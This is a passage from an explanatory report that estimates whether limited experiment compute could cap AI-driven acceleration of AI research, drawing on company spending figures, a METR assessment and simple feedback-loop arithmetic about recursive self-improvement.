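where S is the speed of research, C the compute for experiments and L the amount of research labour, human and AI, all equal to 1 today. If ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. When L grows without limit and C stays at 1, S can't exceed 2<sup>−1/ρ</sup>. That is a 2-fold speed-up if ρ is −1, 4-fold if it is −0.5 and 32-fold if it is −0.2. If ρ is zero or positive, there is no limit. The value is hard to measure because leading companies have increased their compute and their staff at the same time.

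OpenAI's experience suggests that compute is scarce. In its September report, the company calls compute a gating factor that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. It also reports that when new security rules restricted work on Astra-class models in August, the chips allocated to that work fell by 59 percent in a week. Work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity, so researchers evidently had other uses for the chips.

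One reply is that the supply of compute keeps growing. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic will spend nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI's spending is growing by 3x per year. At $3.49 per GPU-hour, $10 billion would pay for about 41 runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If serving users takes half of that compute, the upper end of Patel's estimate, the rest is enough for about 20 runs in a quarter. Most Claude models need less compute than one such run, so Anthropic can probably afford many experiments at a substantial fraction of full size.

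Better methods also produce better models from the same chips. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish credits much recent progress to algorithms rather than just more computing. McCandlish expects that progress could speed up further without much larger training runs as AI does more of the research. This is a good argument against judging progress by the size of the final run. It is weaker evidence about how much compute experiments need, since a small final run may depend on months of compute-heavy tests.

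Agents could also choose experiments more carefully, run smaller ones or predict some of the results, as LM2LM does. But Khatri and colleagues found that small tests can favour the wrong methods, so researchers still need some large runs to find out which methods work at scale.

METR saw no evidence that a lack of experiment compute, or any other bottleneck, would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion. It had better data than any other outside group, but its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted the details.

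Even without a hard limit, the loop may be too weak to sustain itself. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong. In a simple version of this idea, each improvement makes research faster, which leads to a further improvement r times as large. The total effect of one initial improvement is then

1 + r + r<sup>2</sup> + … = 1 / (1 − r)

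as long as r is below 1. A loop that just sustains itself has r = 1, so Naam's estimate would put r at 0.1 to 0.2 today, and each improvement would eventually produce 1.11 to 1.25 times its original effect. Naam still expects very fast progress and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

Mowshowitz reads the same situation very differently in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck. METR's estimate can't settle the disagreement, because a company now working at twice its old pace could end up at 2.2 times that old pace or at 20 times. Repeating the measurement on the next few generations of models would be far more informative, especially if METR also published how much compute went into experiments each time.
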